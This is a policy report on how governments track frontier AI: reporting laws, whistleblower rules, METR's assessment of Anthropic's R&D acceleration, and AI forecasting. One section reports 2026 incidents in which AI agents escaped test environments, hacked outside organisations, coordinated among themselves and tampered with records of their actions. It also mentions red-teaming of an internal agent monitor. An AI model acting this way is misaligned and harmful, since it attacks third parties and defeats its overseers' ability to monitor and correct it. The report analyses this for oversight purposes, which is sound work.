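Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend that governments be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as the number it is set at. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify them. One possible replacement for raw compute is "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods. Companies have used it to decide when to repeat their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI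 repeated them at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Effective compute tracks ability better than raw compute, but an official would find it much harder to check because the adjustment depends on the developer's own research.

The NSA's benchmark avoids the problem by measuring hacking ability directly. But it can't be used until there is a model to test, and it depends on developers submitting their models. A government could sensibly use compute to decide which developers must notify it, then test their models to decide what happens next.

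### The escaped agents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Many people had expected the new laws to bring events like these to officials' attention.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's threshold for reporting. This is because the law defines a critical safety incident as one that involves death, injury or a catastrophe, or one in which a model deceives its own developer to escape its controls. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that broke into a power company's network, hurt nobody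 and caused $900 million in damage might not count either.

Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of the law with a wider definition, under which developers would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request if the event suggested that it could cause critical harm. The legislature replaced this with California's definition before the law took effect. The old wording might have produced many reports about minor unrequested actions by agents. But an agent that breaks into another company's systems is a clear warning even if it does little damage, and a law could require reports of unauthorised access to outside systems without covering every unrequested action.

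OpenAI too now wants California to strengthen SB 53, though it originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older powers to open an investigation in September, subpoena OpenAI for details of its security, and sue the company in November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. A subpoena can obtain far more information than a short incident report, but Bonta's office knew what to investigate only because the attack had become public.

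The European Commission used its new power to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already volunteered some documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts reporting by Euronews. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

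Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies at all, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both sets of incidents happened during tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but these tests may not count as such, because the companies had meant to keep their agents in a controlled environment.

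The Commission has a better argument in the duty to assess systemic risks, which the Act extends to risks that stem from a model's development. Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission may make this argument and treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument seems persuasive if the company already sold the model or a close relative of it in Europe, because the company then already had duties for that model. It is much weaker for a model that the company has never released. If the exemption covers such models completely, the Commission could lack access to them when a dangerous ability first appears.

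Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The companies therefore answered the requests before anyone had settled the legal question, although outsiders don't know how complete the answers are. The process has taken almost five months since the first disclosure, too long for an official who has thirty days to assess a model.

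### Whistleblowers

If OpenAI and Anthropic had said nothing, officials would have depended on the victims to trace the attacks or on an employee to report them. Employees can tell officials about models the officials wouldn't know to ask about, so whistleblowers are a useful check on companies that prefer to disclose little.

SB 53 bans developers from punishing certain employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to raise a concern.

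These rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility this way. Other employees keep their rights under general California law when they report a violation, including a violation of SB 53. They are least protected when they see something dangerous but legal. For example, an engineer who builds the tools for an AI agent might watch it break into the copied network and learn that the company plans to release it anyway. If the company has followed its own framework, the engineer may have no violation to report.

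New York's whistleblower protection is weaker still. The earlier version of the RAISE Act prohibited retaliation, according to the National Law Review, but the final text has no such section. EU whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act, so they also help only if the reported conduct was a breach.

### Burden, trade secrets and leaks

The burden of the state laws looks small for a company with $500 million in revenue, though companies object that reporting takes time and money. Both states let developers put the required disclosures in a model card, which most of them publish anyway, and both can accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The companies' objection would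 become stronger if dozens of states wrote different definitions, because a developer could then spend the first 72 hours after an incident working out which forms to fill in when it needed to be explaining what had happened.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a detailed description of a training method could save a rival months of work. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers make redactions in their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. That is a reasonable compromise for the public documents, but the developer initially decides what to remove, and neither law gives the receiving office a general right to see the full version. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so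 a secret government project could keep some of a company's work out of California's reports.

A leak could do more harm than expose trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could become targets. Criminals, as well as regulators, would be interested in exactly how an agent escaped its controls. Officials can reduce this risk by collecting less information, or by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises. California restricts the internal-use summaries to staff who need to know their contents.

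The public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous, combined figures every year from January 2027, but there are so few developers that these may have to be vague to avoid identifying anyone. This confidentiality will prevent outside experts from catching mistakes in the reports, so the agency's own staff will have to catch them.

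### Who reads the reports

The number of documents is manageable. If ten large developers each sent California four summaries a year, its staff would receive fewer than one a week. Two or three good reviewers could read them all closely and send back questions, but they could not legally require answers.

California's reports go to the state's cybersecurity centre, which runs the reporting portal (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Its staff should be well placed to understand an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but judging whether a company tested its model's abilities properly takes different skills. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) now has at least one specialist, a contributor to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53. Two other contributors have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. The study concludes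 that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York is starting almost from nothing. The new office named its first full-time employee, a former chief lawyer at a software company, in September 2026, less than four months before the law takes effect (張, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, 2026). The office can charge large developers for its running costs, so it doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for state funding. A new centre at Binghamton University will help it review the companies' frameworks, and the state plans to involve more than 80 researchers. The attorney general has set up a separate AI unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

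The researchers could probably take a month to review a framework, but New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. The state gains little from that speed unless someone who understands the report is on duty when it arrives.

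## Tracking AI systems that companies use internally before release

A company's staff use a new AI model before anyone else, often for months, but officials learn most of what they know about it when it is released. The American scheme of June 2026 starts at most 30 days before outside partners get the model, and companies usually publish their model cards at launch. California and New York ask for summaries of some risk assessments of internal use, but neither state can test the models.

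The delay matters more now that companies use their newest models to build the next ones. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects these company figures and warns that a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Internal use can also be dangerous. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI, which were supposed to work separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

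### How far ahead internal models are

If an ability doubles every $T$ months and a company has its models for $L$ months before the public does, the unseen model is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

Companies rarely publish the lead, $L$, but Claude Mythos Preview gives a lower limit. Anthropic released that model only to selected organisations in April 2026, then on 9 June released Claude Fable 5, which its announcement put in the same class, for general use. The lead was therefore at least about two months, plus however long employees had used the model before April. If $T$ is seven months, the doubling time that Bengio and colleagues cite for the complexity of agents' software tasks, a two-month lead gives $2^{2/7} \approx 1.2$. The internal model could then manage tasks about 20% more complex than public models could.

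Both the lead and the doubling time are uncertain. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, a lead of seven months. The doubling time may have shortened. If progress on these tasks were now twice as fast, the doubling time would be 3.5 months, which would square the factor.

| Internal lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
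| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2 | 4 |

The formula also assumes smooth progress, but a single model can jump ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. An official with the power company question would care much more about that jump than about the average.

Companies have also announced results from models that nobody outside the company can use. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, on 4 December 2026. Two days earlier, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*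 credits the proof to a team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

These results show that internal models can do remarkable things, but not how far ahead of released models they are. A company can give its own model far more computing power than a customer could afford, and a released model might have made some of the same progress with the same resources and expert help. Finding out how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the resources would require running both models on the same problems with the same budget.

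### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is the most detailed outside account published of progress within an AI company. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, to look at internal data and interview staff for the assessment, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

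Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and data on how employees used AI. The scores included those of unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try these models itself and was not given the chance. METR would therefore have had to spot any poor testing from Anthropic's records.

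Anthropic could also decline requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed three things the public should be able to track: compute allocation, how much AI research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents.

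METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. For models that were never released publicly, METR could use the date when most employees got access.

| Analysis | New pace as a multiple of the old |
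|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A slow period before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the acceleration.

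Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The newer internal models make that argument hard to maintain, and they raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

All this concerns "well-specified tasks", which have answers that someone can grade. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the finding applies to messier work. A model that improves twice as fast at graded coding problems may not improve twice as fast at navigating an unfamiliar company's network.

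#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers saw early signs that this might change.

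In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the best internal model made them. The average was about 12 times, which METR treats as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why this estimate and the finding that models improve only twice as fast could both be roughly right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

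AI progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and the supply of experimental compute doesn't speed up, the pace rises with the square root of the work done:

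$$\text{pace of better methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{research labour}}$$

Tripling the pace then takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times now, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. This is close to the 12 in the polls, but the match could easily be a coincidence, because the exponent is an assumption and people are bad at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

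#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

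Outsiders can therefore dispute the 1.9, because METR explains how it reached that figure, but they have little basis for assessing the 80%. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible for evidence that describes training methods, which a competitor could copy, but weaker for a growth rate that reveals no method. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted material fell into each category. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

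### The August risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models. The public version of its August 2026 report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

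In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

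The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. Under the policy, as Cotra summarises it, AI counts as having dramatically accelerated progress once the company observes or expects a pace twice the fastest it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. An official who read only the public report would have thought the company was safely below that threshold.

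In early November, Anthropic's filing to sell shares said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, the company amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the February report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. An agency that received only the finished reports would have needed someone able to make the same criticisms, and even that person would have missed the problem in August without the private version.

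### Indicators that companies could report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard figures on AI research automation. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so the idea has some support within the companies that would have to report. They argue that current reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify which indicators to report, and suggest asking for:

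- the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, which would help officials notice an acceleration as it starts;
- how far shortages of compute or data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as long training runs hold progress back;
- how spending divides between staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power to run AI systems as researchers;
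- how the company decides to use a model more widely in its own work, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong.

The spending figures are meant for estimating the returns to research effort, $r$. If AI did all the research, progress would speed up while $r$ was above 1. It would slow down if $r$ was below 1, because new ideas would get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grew. Existing estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are very uncertain. Better estimates would require data that only the companies have.

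*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, proposes tracking a partly different set of indicators: how long a task AI agents can complete alone, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' own views of how much AI helps them. It also suggests that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

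That last figure depends heavily on the measure used. Anthropic had passed 50% by May 2026 when measured by AI's share of approved code, but in August it was about halfway to 50% when measured by the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision. A company could choose a definition that kept it below the threshold, so a reporting rule would have to set one.

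AI companies have started to publish another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI published its trend in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but describes drawbacks to using it as a limit. It doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking ability.

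With enough access, an agency could check some of these indicators much better than others:

| Indicator | What an agency could check | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Task length and scores on private tests | It could run the tests itself | That the company had supplied its best model |
| Pretraining loss | It could try the raw model on its own text | The company's figures for older models |
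| AI's share of code and research | An inspector could count the code in a sample of projects | How much each piece of AI work mattered |
| Division of spending | Payroll and total computing costs | What each computing job was for |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Very little without repeating expensive experiments | Nearly all of it |
| Staff views of AI's help | It could run its own survey | That staff can judge their own speed |
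| Incidents | A sample of the agents' activity logs | That the logs are complete |

So an agency with the model could find out for itself what the model can do, but it would depend on the company to learn why models are improving faster. Sarma and colleagues think companies are best placed to track automation, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They expect companies to hesitate to share such figures if others don't, for fear of competitors and regulators, and suggest agreements under which all of them report.

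Chan and colleagues also consider stronger forms of access, in which governments could require an independent body to evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or place auditors or supervisors within the company. Evaluation before internal use would close most of the gap, but it would be hard to carry out. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and a company that updated its internal model every few weeks would have to either wait for each evaluation or start using new versions before it was finished. Auditors within the company wouldn't delay each new version, and they could see how staff used it.

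### Relying on private evaluators

No government has published anything comparable to METR's assessment, which is a good argument for letting private evaluators do this work. METR had people who could find a weakness in a survey or a benchmark, and it published a week after finishing its work at the company. Anthropic may also have been more open with a non-profit than it would be with a regulator that could fine it. Governments already use METR's expertise. According to its website, METR is a partner of UK AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office.

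METR is also more independent than a paid consultant. It took no fee from Anthropic. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and that UK AISI is among its funders. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research.

The main weakness is that all of this required Anthropic's consent. The company has compared its evaluators to the resident examiners in large banks, but those examiners work for a government regulator, and the bank can't send them away or cancel part of the examination. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

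Redaction terms can also vary. In October Anthropic said it couldn't veto METR's publications and could require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. For the assessment that came out three weeks later, METR describes a right to redact anything non-public.

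The assessment also covers only one company. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks within OpenAI attacking the system that monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. But by mid-October OpenAI had not announced a plan to host evaluators as Anthropic does. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That pledge leaves them a lot of room to choose whom to admit and what to show.

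A government could let bodies like METR do much of the assessment work and still have a legal right to the results. Anthropic redacted the evidence to keep it from competitors, which is a poor reason to withhold it from officials who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full report. A standing legal right to unredacted assessments would be better, because officials wouldn't have to rely on the news to find out what to request.

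The work takes surprisingly little staff time. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's time. Repeating it four times a year at five companies would take ten or eleven people, about a quarter of the staff that CAISI's $10 million could pay for. The hard part would be finding ten people as good as METR's, and under current American law they would still need each company's permission to start.

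## Anticipating risks rather than reacting to them

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured how fast the company's AI was improving up to October 2026. A government that received such an assessment every month could still be unprepared for the next dangerous model, because anticipating risks involves three separate tasks:

- Tracking means measuring what AI systems do now, for instance by testing whether any current model can break into a copy of a power company's network.
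- Forecasting means estimating what they will do later, and when. An official might put the chance that a freely downloadable model will manage the break-in within a year at 60%.
- Early warning ties a signal to a response that officials have already prepared. They might agree that once any model reaches the control equipment in a test, power companies will cut off remote access to that equipment within a week, and decide beforehand who will phone them.

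### Ways to forecast AI progress

The simplest method is to take something officials already track and assume it will keep growing at the same rate. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute does this for hacking. Its testers rate each task by how long a human expert would need, then estimate the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 new data had led them to revise that to 4.7 months. For a model that can handle 16-minute tasks, which was their estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the revision raises the one-year forecast from 45 minutes to 94.

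Expert surveys draw on people who know the technology, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss in their April 2026 RAND review, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116. Opinions also change quickly. A year earlier, the median for outperforming people was 2060.

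Forecasting panels and prediction markets combine many people's estimates and reward accuracy. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who sat on one panel, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September.

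Eighteen months of unusually fast progress would make any optimistic forecaster look good. But in 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that forecasters on Metaculus had expected AI developments too soon. An agency therefore can't correct a panel's forecasts just by making every date earlier.

Sarma and colleagues find forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) especially hard to assess. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Nobody has a track record of predicting it, and few independent teams have checked the most influential forecasting models. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment much more robust evidence than any specific predicted date.

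In a scenario exercise, officials act out a plausible future to see where their plans fail. They can do this without knowing when that future might arrive. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) recommends that public bodies plan for slower, steady and faster progress, because OECD researchers found too little evidence to rule out any of them. The lessons depend on the set-up, though. In games that RAND ran in 2024, players' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

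A threat model breaks a danger into steps. To black out a town, an attacker might have to enter the power company's office network, cross to the control equipment, and operate it before anyone intervenes. Testers can check which steps AI can do, and officials can attach a response to each. Xavier wants such "if-then" triggers to tighten controls automatically. Sarma and colleagues are warier of automatic "trip wires". They note that AI has reached remarkable milestones, such as passing professional exams, without much change in policy, and that people argue about what a milestone means once a model reaches it.

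That history also seems like a good reason to agree on the response beforehand. An automatic response is easier to defend when it is cheap and reversible, such as sending testers to ten power companies, than when it would ban a model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the eight weeks that followed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Experts had seen this kind of danger coming. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip points out that the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real incidents in its 2026 edition. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes a marked jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the month UK AISI shortened its doubling-time estimate. But the table of indicators in Sarma and colleagues' review,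 published the same month Mythos Preview was announced, still described models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations by themselves.

Some officials probably knew about Mythos Preview before the announcement. About a week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety by phone with the heads of leading technology companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. UK AISI describes its work on the model as pre-deployment testing.

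UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 and was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack focused on industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither simulation had active defenders, but an official facing the question about the power company should still have taken the "Cooling Tower" result seriously.

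The American government responded quickly at first, then more slowly:

- On 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met bank chiefs to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).
- On 17 April, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported.
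- On 6 May, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that the White House was studying an order under which developers would have to prove new models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) carried the remark.
- On 7 and 8 May, Anthropic briefed federal agencies' chief information officers, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).
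- On 21 May, the White House postponed the order again. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the retreat to industry pressure.
- On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary testing scheme.

Eight weeks is fairly fast for an executive order. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) explains that officials were already working on AI policy when Mythos Preview made them speed up.

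The government was much slower to get the model to CISA, the agency that advises power companies. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement, more than 40 organisations had Mythos Preview but CISA did not. Anthropic had briefed CISA, and the National Security Agency was using the model even though its parent department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". CISA got access in June, without guidance on how to use the model, according to Defense One (2026).

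By then some people thought the government had overreacted. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported on 20 May that the cybersecurity world had been calmer than the officials. Three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Some sceptics had compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and that version was no better than GPT-5.5.

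The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more flaws simply because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined.

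### Why the model came as a surprise

The surprise arose partly because the model's abilities were hard to predict. Someone who had extended Epoch AI's trend would have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws in about November 2026. Nobody could have drawn exactly that trend in March, because Epoch AI built the index afterwards and some of its most informative benchmarks were new. UK AISI also couldn't measure the full extent of Mythos Preview's abilities, because only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the model completed all six every time.

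Better access might have helped officials predict the model's capabilities. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the earlier trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. If so, an official who knew in the winter that Anthropic was training a much larger model could have expected a jump in capability. The 2023 reporting rule might have provided that information, but President Trump had rescinded it.

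A shortage of expertise did more to weaken the American response than to cause the surprise, since UK AISI had spotted the acceleration by February. CISA was short of staff after a year of cuts. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes a clash between Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's side thought he lacked urgency. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the June order then gave a leading role to the Treasury and only a consulting role to the offices that have most of the government's cyber expertise.

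The biggest failure was probably in early warning. In February, the government could have decided who would lead the response, which agencies would get a dangerous model first, and who would brief the power companies. It didn't need to know exactly when such a model would arrive, and the trend already pointed to one within a year or so. A one-day scenario exercise might have exposed the dispute between the Treasury and the cyber director while it was still harmless.

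### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later, the group changed them sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

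Their main reason was METR's assessment, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Either something quite unlikely had happened or the model was wrong, and the group has been looking for errors in it.

An agency would have struggled to plan around Kokotajlo's forecasts, which changed repeatedly within about a year. Sarma and colleagues record that in late 2025 he moved his AGI forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November the group had returned to 2027, this time for an even more demanding milestone. Each change was a reasonable response to new evidence, but an agency can't rebuild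 its budget every few months.

Other people changed their minds too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many forecasters were reacting to the same heavily redacted assessment by METR. If METR's estimate is too high, many of these forecasts will also be wrong.

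The researcher Ege Erdil still expects slower progress. In a debate on 27 November, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The difference between 2027 and 2040 matters a great deal for planning a pension system, but other decisions can be the same on either view.

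### When to prepare

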